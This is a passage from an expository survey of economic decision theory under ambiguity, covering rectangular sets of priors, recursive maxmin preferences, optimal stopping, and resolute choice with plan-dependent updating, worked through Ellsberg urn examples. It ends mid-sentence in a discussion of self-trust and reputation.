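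The outcome changes if the models also differ in the payoff. Suppose one consultant expects competitors to arrive at a rate of 0.4 and a payoff of 1 + t, while the other expects a rate of 0.2 and a payoff of 0.9 + t. The second consultant's payoff from launching immediately is always lower, so that consultant's model determines whether the agent waits, even though the first consultant's hazard rate is higher. At the start, the agent's best plan is to launch at time 1.5, which is worth 1.37 in the worst case. A naive agent keeps postponing the launch until time 4.1, which is worth only 0.99 in the worst case when evaluated at the start.

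Here, foresight does help, because an earlier self can prevent the delay by acting first. The sophisticated agent works backwards from 4.1, finding the latest earlier time at which she would rather launch than wait until 4.1. She then repeats this step from the time she just found, and continues until no earlier time qualifies. In this example she finds twelve such times. She launches at the earliest, about 2.25, for a value of 1.32.

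As the disagreement about payoffs shrinks to nothing, the sophisticated agent's launch time approaches 1.5, the date at which she would launch if the payoffs were identical. The naive agent's launch time approaches 4, but with identical payoffs she too would launch at 1.5. Predictions for naive agents therefore depend on a detail that a modeller can hardly measure. (Auster and Kellner assume that she doesn't randomise. If she can, and there are two models, she launches at random during an interval instead of at a fixed time.)

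The same principle explains the drug company's long search. Dropping the drug yields nothing if it works, so the payoff from stopping depends on the state. When the company is about to drop the drug, the belief that makes dropping look worst is the highest probability that the drug works, which is also the belief that most favours searching on. Auster and Kellner also consider the mirror-image problem of an agent who waits at a cost for something good, such as an investor waiting for a breakthrough. If the loss from giving up is the same under every model, she gives up as soon as that is optimal under any one of them. If the loss differs across models, she may persist for too long. Ambiguity can therefore make people impatient or stubborn, depending on whether they know what they would get by stopping.

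These results assume that the agent never discards a model, however badly it has predicted so far. Auster and Kellner instead let her drop any model under which her observations are less likely than some fraction of their likelihood under the best-fitting model. In the start-up example, the absence of a competitor counts against the consultant who predicts a high hazard rate. If the fraction is higher, she may drop that consultant's model before the time at which she would have launched to prevent further delay. Her earlier selves, who still take the warning seriously, then launch sooner. If the fraction is so high that she drops the model before any self would want to launch early, she waits until the date the other consultant recommends. Raising the fraction can therefore make a sophisticated agent act earlier, but raising it far enough can make her act later.

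## Rectangular sets of priors and recursive maxmin preferences

A modeller can prevent reversals like those of the drug company and the start-up by giving the agent a set of priors suited to the news she expects. Epstein and Schneider identified exactly which sets prevent such reversals. Economists now use their model, recursive maxmin, in finance and macroeconomics.

### Taking the minimum one step at a time

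Fix in advance what the agent will learn and when. Suppose first that there is a single announcement, which tells her which of the events E₁, …, Eₙ has occurred, and that every prior gives each of them a positive probability. A prior then has two parts: the probabilities of the announcements, and a conditional distribution for what remains unknown after each one. Take the announcement probabilities from one prior p₀ in the set C, the conditional distribution after E₁ from another prior p₁, and so on. Together they form a new distribution,

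q = p₀(E₁) · p₁(· | E₁) + … + p₀(Eₙ) · pₙ(· | Eₙ)

The set C is rectangular if it contains every q that the agent can build this way. If she expects several announcements, the same condition must hold at every point in the tree, with the probabilities of the next announcement taking the place of p₀. Any set contains the combinations whose parts all come from the same prior, so rectangularity only requires it to also contain those that mix parts from different priors.

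For a rectangular set, a maxmin agent can work backwards.

1. The expected utility of an act f under q is the sum of p₀(Eᵢ) times the expected utility of f under pᵢ given Eᵢ.
2. Since C contains every combination, finding the worst prior in C amounts to choosing p₀, p₁, …, pₙ separately.
3. The weights p₀(Eᵢ) are never negative. Whatever p₀ is, the worst choice of pᵢ is therefore the one that minimises expected utility given Eᵢ. This minimum is V(f | Eᵢ), the value that her later self gives f after prior-by-prior updating.
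4. Only the choice of p₀ remains, so V(f) = min { p₀(E₁) · V(f | E₁) + … + p₀(Eₙ) · V(f | Eₙ) : p₀ ∈ C }.

Suppose she will value f at least as highly as g after every announcement. Then the sum in step 4 is at least as high for f as for g under every p₀, and so is its minimum over p₀. She therefore ranks f at least as high as g today, and strictly higher if she will strictly prefer it after at least one announcement. If C is not rectangular, step 2 fails, and the formula in step 4 gives only a lower bound on V(f).

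When the agent consumes something in every period, the same argument gives the recursive formula

Vₜ(h) = u(hₜ) + β · min { Eₘ[Vₜ₊₁(h)] : m ∈ Mₜ }

where h is a consumption plan, β is a discount factor and Mₜ is the set of probabilities that she considers plausible for the next announcement.

Epstein and Schneider derive this formula from five axioms about her preferences at each point in the tree.

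- Her preferences satisfy consequentialism.
- At each point they satisfy Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms for maxmin.
- Her ranking of plans that involve known risks but no ambiguity does not depend on the state or the date.
- She is dynamically consistent.
- She regards every event in the tree as possible.

The axioms hold if and only if the maxmin formula represents her preferences for some β, some utility function and some closed, convex, rectangular set of priors, updated prior by prior. The axioms imply the updating rule, so it is not a separate assumption.

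Consistency requires a rectangular set of priors. A consistent agent's value today can depend on her future only through tomorrow's values, and Epstein and Schneider show that this dependence has the maxmin form, with a minimum over the probabilities of the next announcement. Her value today is therefore the minimum over all the combinations q. It is also the minimum over her own set of priors, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem allows only one such set, so the two sets must be equal.

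Any choice of one-step-ahead probability sets, one at each point in the tree, generates exactly one rectangular set. Whether a given set of priors is rectangular depends on the tree. The urn's original priors, with P(amber) = 1/3 and b between 0 and 2/3, are rectangular if the agent will hear whether the ball is amber. That announcement has the same probability under all the priors, and if the ball is not amber, any division between blue and green is possible. The priors are not rectangular if she will hear whether the ball is green. No set with any ambiguity about the urn is rectangular for every possible announcement, unless some of its priors rule out a colour.

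### What happens to the 30 amber balls

Let n be the probability of "not green" and r the probability of amber given "not green". In the original set, n = 1/3 + b and r = (1/3)/(1/3 + b). Each ranges from 1/3 to 1, but their product, the probability of amber, is always 1/3, so one rises as the other falls.

The rectangular hull of these priors, the smallest rectangular set that contains them, combines every n between 1/3 and 1 with every r in the same range. The probability of amber, nr, can now range from 1/9 to 1. The agent therefore guards against urns with as few as 10 amber balls and as many as 90, although she knows there are 30.

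| Bet | Probability of winning | Maxmin value, original set | Maxmin value, hull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amber | nr | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Blue | n(1 − r) | 0 | 0 |
| Blue or green | 1 − nr | 2/3 | 0 |
| Amber or green | 1 − n(1 − r) | 1/3 | 1/3 |

She still prefers amber to blue, but she now prefers amber-or-green to blue-or-green, reversing Ellsberg's second choice. Under the hull, blue and green no longer hedge each other. The worst case for blue-or-green is n = 1 and r = 1, where the ball is certainly amber. No prior in the original set is close to this.

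In the urn tree, the agent with the hull takes the safe option s whatever the green payoff x is, because after "not green" s pays 1/2 while the better of the two bets is worth 1/3 to her. When x = 0, an agent with the original set bets on amber, which she knows will win with probability 1/3. The agent with the hull instead takes s, which is worth only 1/6 if the urn holds no blue balls.

She also accepts free information about whether the ball is green, because her best bet is worth 1/3 whether she bets before or after learning it. So with the hull she is no longer willing to pay to avoid the information, but only because the hull makes the bet on blue-or-green worthless to her.

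A narrower set of priors reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. In *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality*, Bastianello, Faro and Santos (2021) let the probability of blue range from 1/6 to 1/2 and calculate that, under the hull, amber-or-green is worth 1/2 and blue-or-green 4/9. If the probability of blue is within 0.01 of 1/3, the probability of amber in the hull ranges from about 0.323 to 0.343. The ranking still flips, but the agent loses very little information about the probability of amber.

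Epstein and Schneider accept that dynamic consistency is problematic for the urn. The comparison between amber and blue-or-green is more troubling. Every prior in the original set gives these bets winning probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. Under the hull, however, amber is worth 1/9 and blue-or-green is worth 0, so the agent prefers amber even though she knows it is half as likely to win. Ghirardato and colleagues use an example of this kind to argue that dynamic consistency is compelling only for comparisons that ambiguity does not affect.

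### Can the added priors be justified?

Epstein and Schneider distinguish the probability laws that the agent considers possible from the set of priors that represents her preferences. The second set also reflects her backward reasoning, so it may contain distributions that she does not believe could be true. On this reading, she knows that there are 30 amber balls but evaluates plans as though she did not. This answers the objection that she holds a false belief, but it does not change how she ranks the bets.

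How much an agent loses by using a rectangular set of priors depends on what she knows. Suppose a price rises or falls every day, and she knows only that the probability of a rise is between 0.4 and 0.6 each day and may change from day to day. A bet that pays 1 if two successive moves go in the same direction is worth 0.4 to her, because after either move the worst case is a 0.4 chance of repeating it. The set that gives this value is rectangular, and it matches what she knows. But if she knew that the probability p was the same on both days, the bet would be worth 0.5, since p² + (1 − p)² is never less than 0.5. The rectangular set would then discard her knowledge that p is constant. Epstein and Schneider favour applications of the first kind, where it is natural to describe beliefs one step at a time.

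Shrinking the set of priors instead of enlarging it does not help in the urn example, because it would leave a single prior, as it does under Hill's test of consistency.

Bastianello and colleagues defend the hull with axioms. They treat each prior as the opinion of an expert and begin with a unanimity rule, under which the group prefers one policy to another only if every expert does. When the experts disagree, the group follows the most pessimistic one, which is the maxmin rule. As in the urn tree, the group can then reverse its preferences after news. The group may then admit new experts, subject to three conditions given in the 2020 version of the paper.

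1. Ex-ante coherence: if the original experts agree on how a bet on one of the coming announcements compares with a sure payment, the enlarged group agrees too.
2. Ex-post coherence: if the original experts would agree on a ranking after an announcement, so would the enlarged group.
3. Prudence: the enlarged group never agrees on a ranking that the original experts did not agree on.

Prudence requires the enlarged set to contain every original prior. Ex-post coherence requires that, after each announcement, every added prior has the same posterior as some original prior. Ex-ante coherence requires every added prior to assign the announcements the same probabilities as some original prior. The largest set that meets these conditions is the rectangular hull of the original set.

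The conditions preserve agreement about "green" against "not green", and about amber against blue once the agent has heard "not green". They don't preserve the agreement that 30 balls are amber, because no announcement reveals that directly. Bastianello and colleagues accept the resulting reversal between amber and blue-or-green, and attribute it to an increase in ambiguity. Their position is open to the same objection as Hill's: a mere promise of news should not change the agent's beliefs about the urn.

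Ceron and Vergopoulos (2020), in *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors*, derive the same hull from different axioms and motivate it with an example. An urn holds 100 balls, with as many red as yellow and as many blue as pink. One ball is drawn, and the agent will be told either that it is red or blue, or that it is yellow or pink. A bet that pays 1 on blue or yellow wins with probability 1/2 under every prior. After either announcement, however, its probability of winning could be anything from 0 to 1, and she would prefer a sure 1/2. Ceron and Vergopoulos argue that the original priors do not reflect the ambiguity she will face after the announcement, and that she has reason to take it into account now. Under their axioms, she follows the evidence only for payoffs that the next announcement will settle, and otherwise favours the less ambiguous option.

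They also answer Al-Najjar and Weinstein's complaint that a theory of updating should not confine itself to convenient information structures. They allow evidence of any form, from which the agent constructs a rectangular set. This widens the theory's scope, but the set still depends on the order in which she receives the news, and an observer cannot generally infer the evidence from her choices.

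For some sets of priors, taking the rectangular hull does not change a decision maker's beliefs about what she cares about. Lim (2026) studies when this happens in *Partially Identified Ambiguity*. In one example, a policy's effect in a study population was either −2 or 2, with equal probability, and its effect in the target population is within 1 of its effect in the study population. The decision maker's payoff is the effect in the target population if she approves the policy and 0 if she rejects it. She will see data that indicate the correct sign of the effect with probability 0.9.

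- Suppose she is sure that the expected effect in the target population is 0. Approving regardless of the data is then worth 0 under every prior. After bad news, the lowest expected effect is −2.4, and after good news it is 0.8. The average of these is −0.8, so the hull makes her prefer to reject a policy that she knows breaks even.
- Suppose instead that the effect could be distributed in any way within 1 of the study result. Approving regardless of the data is then worth −1, whether she takes the minimum once or step by step, because one prior (an effect of −3 or 1) is the worst case after both kinds of news.

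Lim's theorem generalises the contrast. Lim groups together possible values of the unknown quantity that the data cannot tell apart. When all the priors agree on the probability of each piece of data, the hull adds no new beliefs about the unknown quantity if and only if the set of priors fixes each group's probability and lets the distribution within each group vary independently of the others. The statistician's ranking of actions that ignore the data then stays the same. Lim concludes that she should minimise the worst case after seeing the data only if her priors have this form.

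The original urn priors are rectangular if the agent will learn only whether the ball is amber or in the blue-green group. The four-colour urn's priors are not, because the share of red among red and blue determines the share of yellow among yellow and pink. The theorem does not apply to the urn tree, where the priors differ in the probability they assign to "not green", but the problem has a similar cause. The agent knows something that links different parts of the tree, and the rectangular hull adds priors that violate that link.

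### Stopping problems with a rectangular set

With a rectangular set, an agent can solve a stopping problem much as she would with a single prior. Riedel (2009), in *Optimal Stopping With Multiple Priors*, extended the standard theory to this case. If Xₜ is the payoff from stopping at time t, the value of the problem is

Uₜ = max { Xₜ , min Eₘ[Uₜ₊₁] }

where the minimum covers the probabilities m that she considers plausible for the next step. She stops as soon as Uₜ equals Xₜ. No later self will disagree, so she doesn't need an equilibrium between selves.

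Suppose the agent must sell a house within three days. Each day brings an offer of 10, with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, or of 4, and she cannot return to an offer she has refused. On the second day, waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4, so she refuses 4. On the first day, waiting is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 6.4 = 7.84, so she refuses 4 then too. She behaves exactly like a seller who is certain that the probability is 0.4. Riedel notes that the worst-case prior is easy to find when payoffs are monotone, as they are here because a higher offer is always better. That prior is harder to find for the bet on two price moves in the same direction, where the worst case after either move is a move in the opposite direction.

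A similar switch determines the result in Epstein and Ji (2019), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*. Their agent can bet on a colour from an urn with equal numbers of red and blue balls, or from an ambiguous urn in which the proportion of red is either ½ + k or ½ − k. The probability that the bias is towards red lies between (1 − ε)/2 and (1 + ε)/2. Before betting, she can watch a noisy signal at a cost of c per unit of time. The signal Z drifts at a rate equal to the bias, and its noise has standard deviation σ. Let

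ℓ(r) = 2 · log(r/(1 − r)) − 1/r + 1/(1 − r)

and let r̂ be the number between 1/2 and 1 for which ℓ(r̂) = 2k³/(cσ²). If (1 + ε)/2 is at least r̂, she refuses to learn at all and bets on the known urn. Otherwise she watches until Z reaches an upper or a lower boundary, and then bets on red or blue from the ambiguous urn.

Once she starts learning, she never returns to the known urn. She is sure that there is a bias of size k, so she treats a signal near zero as noise and keeps the beliefs she started with. If the known urn were the best choice then, it would have been the best choice at the start.

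With k = 1/8, σ = 1 and c = 0.01, the cutoff for ε is 0.0488. At ε = 0.04 she watches for about 0.61 units of time on average, and at ε = 0.05 she doesn't watch at all. Neither value involves much ambiguity: at ε = 0.05 she values a bet on red from the ambiguous urn at 0.494, compared with 0.5 for the known urn. (The stakes are also small. Even without ambiguity, the chance to learn is worth only 0.006.)

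Epstein and Ji attribute the refusal to her worst-case beliefs. When the evidence favours red, she fears that the bias is towards blue and that the next signals will cancel the evidence, and when it favours blue, she fears the opposite. Learning therefore looks slow and expensive to her. No single prior produces this pattern, which appears only because the rectangular set lets her switch priors as the signal changes sign.

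With larger stakes, k = 1/4 and c = 0.005, she refuses to learn whenever ε is above about 0.59. One plan available to her is to watch until Z reaches 4.25 in either direction and then bet accordingly. This plan is worth 0.63 after the cost of watching, whether the bias is towards red or blue, while the known urn is worth 0.5. When ε is above the threshold, she therefore rejects a plan that does better than the known urn in both of the cases she considers possible. A maxmin agent who used only the original priors and could commit would adopt the plan however large ε was.

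Epstein and Ji also study a test between two hypotheses, where the agent cannot choose a known urn instead. She accepts a hypothesis once every belief in her set gives it a probability above a cutoff. If the payoffs are symmetric, this cutoff is slightly lower than for an agent with a single prior. She therefore stops whenever every agent with one of her priors would stop and choose the same hypothesis, but she may also stop when all of them would continue.

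Once Epstein and Ji's agent starts watching, she never stops between her two boundaries, unlike Auster, Che and Mierendorff's agent, who may quit at random there when ambiguity is large. Epstein and Ji object to advising anyone to adopt preferences that lead to inconsistent plans and then act strategically against her future selves. Judging by the example with a value of 0.63, their alternative is not obviously better advice.

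### The same repair for other preferences

Theorists have made other models of ambiguity recursive too. Variational preferences attach a penalty to each prior and value an act at the lowest sum of expected utility and penalty, so the agent can take some priors more seriously than others. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini gave a dynamic version in 2006, in which a condition on the penalties plays the part of rectangularity. According to *Multiple-prior valuation of cash flows subject to capital requirements* (2021), Engelage extended Riedel's stopping theory to these preferences. Siniscalchi (2011) did something similar for a model that combines one baseline prior with an adjustment for ambiguity. (For α-maxmin, a rectangular set is not enough.)

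An agent with smooth ambiguity preferences applies a concave function φ to her expected utility under each prior, then takes a weighted average over the priors instead of the minimum. Because φ is concave, she dislikes expected utility that varies across priors. In the recursive version, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji published in 2009, she repeats this evaluation at every step and updates the weights by Bayes' rule.

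This agent can also lose Ellsberg's preference in the urn tree. Suppose that she gives equal weight to an urn with no blue balls and one with no green balls, and that φ is the square root. In a single choice, she values blue-or-green at 0.67 and amber-or-green at 0.62. Now suppose she will first hear whether the ball is green. After "not green", her weight on the urn with no green balls rises to 3/4, and she values a bet on amber at about 0.47 and a bet on blue at 0.375. Working backwards, she values amber-or-green at 0.63 and blue-or-green at 0.56. Her beliefs about the 30 amber balls have not changed, since both urns contain them. She has given up reduction, because she now values the same bet differently depending on whether news will arrive before the payoff.

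## Sticking to the original plan: resolute choice and plan-dependent updating

Rectangular sets and recursive preferences make the agent consistent by changing how she ranks bets before any news arrives. She can also be consistent while keeping her original set of priors, her original plan and Ellsberg's choices, if she gives up consequentialism. In the urn tree, her bet after learning that the ball is not green then depends on what green would have paid.

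### Should a prize she can no longer win affect her bet?

To a consequentialist this looks like a mistake. The agent can no longer win the green prize, whichever colour she picks, and it is odd to choose a bet for the sake of something that cannot happen.

Machina answered in 1989 by comparing risk to consumption. Someone who had pasta for lunch may not want it for dinner, and she need not choose dinner as though she had skipped lunch. On Machina's view, a risk that the agent has run is likewise part of what she has consumed, even if the event it depended on did not occur. So at time 1 she should still rank whole acts, including the green payoff. When green pays 1, the bet on blue completes an act worth 2/3 and the bet on amber completes one worth 1/3, so she bets on blue.

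Part of this argument is hard to dispute. An agent who makes Ellsberg's choices does not value her payoff on blue separately from her payoff on green, so her preferences are not separable before the news. A critic who claims that they must become separable afterwards needs an argument beyond consequentialism, which is only the assumption that they do.

Lunch still affects the agent after she has eaten it, because it leaves her full, but it is less clear that a risk still matters to her once it has gone unrealised. In Ellsberg's problem, the green prize mattered because urns with few blue balls hold many green ones. Once she knows that the ball is not green, that prize cannot make up for a shortage of blue balls. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, object on these grounds that a resolute agent in this problem refuses to take account of a change in her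 information that she saw coming.

Even if past risks matter, the time-0 ranking should not necessarily settle the choice, because the green prize could still matter at time 1 but to a different degree than at time 0.

McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) argues more from results. According to Lotito's review, *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, McClennen's resolute agent follows her first ranking of the plans in her later choices, even when she would by then prefer something else. In the urn tree with a green payoff of 1, she gets a plan worth 2/3, while the sophisticated agent gets 1/2 and the naive one 1/3. She also has no reason to pay to avoid free information.

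But these are all time-0 values. If the time-1 self has updated prior by prior, she values the bet on blue at 0 and the bet on amber at 1/3, and by her standard the resolute agent does worst. McClennen's argument therefore persuades only someone who already thinks the earlier standard has authority over the later one. DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, denies that it does, following the philosopher Brian Hedden's idea of time-slice rationality. On that view, a person at different times is not a single decision-maker, so her present self has no special duty to do what an earlier self wanted.

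*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) considers the charge that agents with non-separable preferences end up badly off by their own standards. It argues that if an agent values her attitudes to uncertain prospects for their own sake, her behaviour in a decision tree does not show that she is irrational.

### Updating only the priors that support the plan

Under Machina's rule, the agent keeps weighing a payoff that she knows she will not get. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) reaches the same bets with a time-1 preference that gives green no weight. The agent in that paper uses maxmin. When she has chosen a plan and then learns that event E has occurred, she updates only some of her priors, using Bayes' rule.

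1. She compares the plan with the other acts that were open to her and that pay the same as the plan outside E.
2. She finds the priors in her original set under which the plan has the highest expected utility in this comparison.
3. She picks one of these priors, r, and updates it.
4. She may then add the update of any other prior that values the plan, given E, at least as highly as r does, as long as the resulting set is closed and convex.

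The plan's worst case in the new set is then r. No alternative does better than the plan under r, so none can have a higher minimum. The plan is still optimal, so she is willing to carry it out.

The restriction in the first step keeps the requirement sensible. Someone who spreads a fixed budget over several bets will wish, once she knows which event occurred, that she had put all her money on it, but that regret is not a change of plan.

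In the urn tree with a green payoff of 1, the plan is to bet on blue. This plan is optimal under every prior in which blue is at least as likely as amber, which has probability 1/3. After "not green", updating these priors gives blue a probability between 1/2 and 2/3. If the agent keeps them all, she values the bet on blue at 1/2 and the bet on amber at 1/3. When green pays 0, the plan is to bet on amber. She then keeps the posteriors that give blue a probability between 0 and 1/2, and values the bet on amber at 1/2 and the bet on blue at 0.

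Hanany and Klibanoff's example has the same structure, with a narrower set of priors. If the probability of blue lies between 1/4 and 5/12, the probability of amber after "not green" ranges from 4/9 to 4/7. The rule keeps the part of this range above 1/2 when green pays 0 and the part below 1/2 when green pays 1.

Any closed, convex subset of these sets would also support the plan. The table shows the largest sets, which keep as much ambiguity as consistency allows.

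| Updating rule | Probability of blue, green pays 0 | Bet | Probability of blue, green pays 1 | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior by prior | 0 to 2/3 | amber | 0 to 2/3 | amber |
| Maximum likelihood | 2/3 | blue | 2/3 | blue |
| Hanany and Klibanoff's largest set | 0 to 1/2 | amber | 1/2 to 2/3 | blue |

Neither prior-by-prior nor maximum-likelihood updating guarantees that the agent keeps to the plan. Prior-by-prior updating reverses the plan when green pays 1. Maximum-likelihood updating reverses it when green pays 0, because the prior that makes "not green" most likely is the one with 60 blue balls. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, present maximum-likelihood updating as a possible link to classical statistics, where choosing the hypothesis that best fits the data is standard practice.

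### Why the update must depend on the choice problem

The table does not yet prove that the green payoff has to matter, because an agent who always kept the single posterior 1/2 would be indifferent between the two bets and could carry out either plan. Hanany and Klibanoff rule out this possibility by adding a hedge to the urn tree, a sure 0.6 that the agent can take after "not green". Her best plans at time 0 are the same as before. But she will now bet on blue only if every posterior she keeps gives blue at least 0.6, and on amber only if every one gives blue at most 0.4. No set of posteriors satisfies both conditions.

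Even the event and the plan together do not determine the update. Suppose her plan pays 2 on amber and 1 on blue or green, which is worth 4/3 under every prior. After learning "not green", she can switch to one alternative, and green pays 1 whether or not she switches.

- If the alternative pays 3.5 on amber and nothing on blue, switching is worth 7/6 at time 0. She will stay with her plan only if the highest probability of blue that she keeps is at least 0.6.
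- If the alternative is a sure 1.6, switching is worth 1.2 at time 0. She will stay with her plan only if the highest probability of blue that she keeps is at most 0.4.

Under plan-dependent updating, the agent must know which options she turned down in order to update her beliefs. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that no dynamically consistent rule of this kind can ignore the feasible set, so any rule that selects priors using only the event, such as maximum-likelihood updating, will lead her to reverse some plan.

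This result is compatible with that of Epstein and Le Breton, who also gave up consequentialism but found that consistent beliefs must be a single distribution. They required news to preserve the ranking of all acts that agree outside the event. Hanany and Klibanoff require only that the chosen plan remain at least as good as the feasible alternatives, and they show that stronger versions of this requirement are impossible for maxmin agents. For example, suppose green pays 1 and after "not green" she can choose among three options.

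| Payoff on amber | Payoff on blue | Value at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 4/3 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 7/6 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |

She plans to take the first. To be willing to do so at time 1, she must keep a set of probabilities in which the highest probability of blue is exactly 1/2, and then all three options are worth 1.5 to her. She can still follow her plan, but she is now indifferent between it and the alternatives, whereas before she strictly preferred it.

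When the set of priors is rectangular, the largest-set rule gives the same result as prior-by-prior updating, so it extends Epstein and Schneider's model to news that their model excludes. *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends the approach to ambiguity-averse preferences in general and to models based on regret. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) gives algorithms for maxmin agents.

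The rule is strange as an account of belief, because the prize on green is no evidence about the urn. Yet after "not green", the agent sets aside every urn with fewer than 30 blue balls if green would have paid 1, and every urn with more than 30 if it would have paid 0. A colleague who took over her bet at time 1 with the same information but no plan of her own would have no reason to set aside either group. Hanany and Klibanoff acknowledge that one can read consistency psychologically, as rationalisation in which beliefs support earlier choices. The rule makes more sense as a description of how a resolute agent would have to value things than as advice on what to believe.

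### Can an observer tell that a resolute agent dislikes ambiguity?

A resolute agent can also carry out plans that let a coin toss decide a choice. Raiffa's argument against Ellsberg's choices depended on this, since a bettor who follows the result of the toss has no reason to pay to bet on an urn with known proportions instead. *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade 2022) generalises the point by showing that, in any single decision problem, an expected-utility agent with a suitable prior would be willing to make the same choice as an ambiguity-averse agent who can randomise and always follows through.

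The proof treats each act as a list of its utilities in the different states. Because the agent can randomise, the lists available to her form a convex set. None of them is better in every state than the one she chose, or she would have chosen it instead. A plane through her choice therefore separates the available lists from all those that are better in every state. The plane's coefficients are never negative, so after rescaling to add up to 1 they form a probability distribution. If this distribution were her only prior, the same choice would be optimal.

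For example, the resolute maxmin agent bets on blue when green pays 1, as would someone sure that the urn holds 40 blue balls. She bets on amber when green pays 0, as would someone sure that it holds 20 blue balls. A Bayesian could make either choice, but would need a different prior for each. An observer who sees her choose in both problems, with the same urn, can therefore still detect Ellsberg's pattern.

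The same holds for games, where each player faces a decision problem once the others' strategies are fixed. Bade concludes that any equilibrium among fully consistent, ambiguity-averse players is also an equilibrium of a game in which each player has a single prior. Economists who wanted new predictions about voting, communication or mechanism design have therefore assumed inconsistent updating.

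An observer who sees only one equilibrium will find nothing that a Bayesian could not have done, but ambiguity can still enlarge the set of equilibria. An earlier draft, *Dynamic Semi-Consistency* (Bade, 2016), describes a game with two players and a hidden state, λ or ρ. Both players allow any probability of λ from 0.1 to 0.9. Two strategy pairs pay each player 2 in either state. A player who deviates from the first pair gets 5 in state λ and nothing in ρ, and one who deviates from the second gets 5 in ρ and nothing in λ. Either deviation is worth 0.5 in the worst case, so both pairs are equilibria. A player with a single prior would stay with the first pair only if the probability of λ were at most 2/5, and with the second only if it were at least 3/5, so the game cannot have both equilibria if the players have fixed single priors.

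Bade's own remedy is to weaken consistency. A semi-consistent agent sticks to her plan when she receives news about the world, but learning how an independent coin landed does not change her preferences over bets. Bade proves that an agent who strictly dislikes ambiguity cannot treat coins this way and also be fully consistent. If she plans to bet on black after heads, full consistency requires her to rank that bet after heads at least as high as a known 50% chance of a slightly smaller prize. But she ranked it lower before the toss, and the result of the toss is no evidence about the urn. The semi-consistent agent keeps her original ranking, foresees that she would not follow the plan after the toss, and takes the known chance.

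Her dislike of ambiguity now shows in her choices. In another of Bade's examples, two states are equally likely, and a signal reveals the state with probability 0.7. Otherwise, the signal leaves the probability of each state between 1/3 and 2/3. The agent can bet on either state for a prize of 21 or take a sure 10. After the uninformative signal, each bet is worth 7 in the worst case, so she takes the 10. An agent with a single prior would never do this, because she would value at least one of the bets at 10.5 or more. A fully consistent agent would toss a coin between the bets, which is worth 10.5.

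Semi-consistency also protects the agent from dilation. If she knows that an event has probability 3/5, she will not abandon her bet on it just because a signal has made that probability ambiguous. Auster, Che and Mierendorff's solution to the Wald problem makes the opposite assumption, that the agent obeys her random device but cannot keep to a plan when news arrives. Bade's principled reason for treating coins differently is that they are irrelevant to the bets, but this does not explain how the agent keeps to her other plans. For that, Bade relies on either plan-dependent preferences like Hanany and Klibanoff's or beliefs suited to the expected news, as in Hill's theory.

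### The parallel with fairness

Bradley and Stefánsson compare ambiguity aversion with a preference that few people consider irrational. The economist Peter Diamond imagined someone who must give an indivisible good to one of two equally deserving people. Many would rather toss a coin than choose one of them, although the two outcomes are equally good. Like Ellsberg's choices, this preference violates separability across events. Bradley and Stefánsson explain both by supposing that people value chances in themselves, and that a 50% chance of a good is worth more than half as much as the good.

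In a variant, the decision-maker's preferences conflict over time. She can give the good to R, or toss a coin between B and G, in which case the good loses a little of its value. She prefers the toss because it spreads the chances more evenly. If the coin selects B, giving the good to R would now avoid the small loss, and it seems too late to treat people fairly with this toss. A consequentialist who foresees this would never toss the coin.

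Yet people often settle things by tossing a coin and then follow the result. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that people have good reason to do so. The toss gave B and G a real chance, and ignoring the result would take that benefit back. This also explains why she should not toss again if the coin selects B, even though tossing seemed the best option beforehand. A second toss would give G an overall chance of three in four and B only one in four.

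The reason lies in the past, so acting on it violates consequentialism, unless the description of the outcome includes the fairness of the procedure. The example therefore shows that dynamic inconsistency is not enough to establish irrationality merely because a non-separable preference conflicts with consequentialism and reduction. A preference for fairness conflicts with them in the same way. A critic who accepts the coin toss must explain what is wrong with ambiguity aversion in particular.

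However, the parallel does not justify the resolute bettor's choice. At time 0, the plan to bet on blue when green pays 1 is attractive because its chance of winning is known to be 2/3. After "not green", the chance of winning is known only to lie between 0 and 2/3. Switching to amber would not take back a benefit that anyone has already received. Bradley and Stefánsson therefore keep consequentialism for Ellsberg's problem and give up reduction. They argue that an agent who expects news is in a different position from one who bets once, and may rank the bets differently.

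Hanany and Klibanoff reject that option because it eliminates Ellsberg's choices from the tree. An agent who considers only the remaining bets must bet on the same colour whatever green pays. They also doubt that the timing of news should change how an agent treats uncertainty. The disagreement is about whether the urn tree and the one-shot bet are the same problem. If they are, someone who stands by Ellsberg's choices has reason to be resolute. If expecting news makes them different problems, she has no original preference to stick to.

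### What holds a resolute agent to her plan?

Lotito recounts an example by the economist Peter Hammond about a person who is considering an addictive drug. She would most like to take it for a while and stop before it harms her. Her second choice is never to start, and the worst result is addiction. If she starts, she will prefer to continue. The sophisticated agent never starts, and the resolute agent starts and then stops. Few people would trust themselves to stop as planned. The agent in the urn tree has no craving, but she faces the same difficulty in following her plan, because her time-1 self has to place the bet unless a device does it for her.

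Hanany and Klibanoff's rule gives her a preference at time 1 that supports the plan, so she needs no willpower. It does not explain why she would come to have that preference, and in the example with three options it leaves her merely willing to follow the plan. McClennen holds that rational people can coordinate with their future selves and be guided by plans they have deliberately adopted, but this does not explain where the ability comes from.

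Reputation offers a more concrete mechanism. *Agents Can Get Stuck in Self-distrusting Equilibria* describes models by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2004) and by de Font Reaulx (2025) in which an agent keeps her commitments so that she can go on trusting herself. Suppose that she faces a new, unrelated urn tree with a green payoff of 1 in every period, and that she values each period's payoffs at δ times those of the period before. As long as she has always kept her plans, she chooses c and bets on blue, which is worth 2/3 per tree. If she ever switches to amber, her later selves stop trusting her and take s, which is worth 1/2. Switching gains her 1/3 now and costs her 1/6 in every later period. She therefore keeps her plan if

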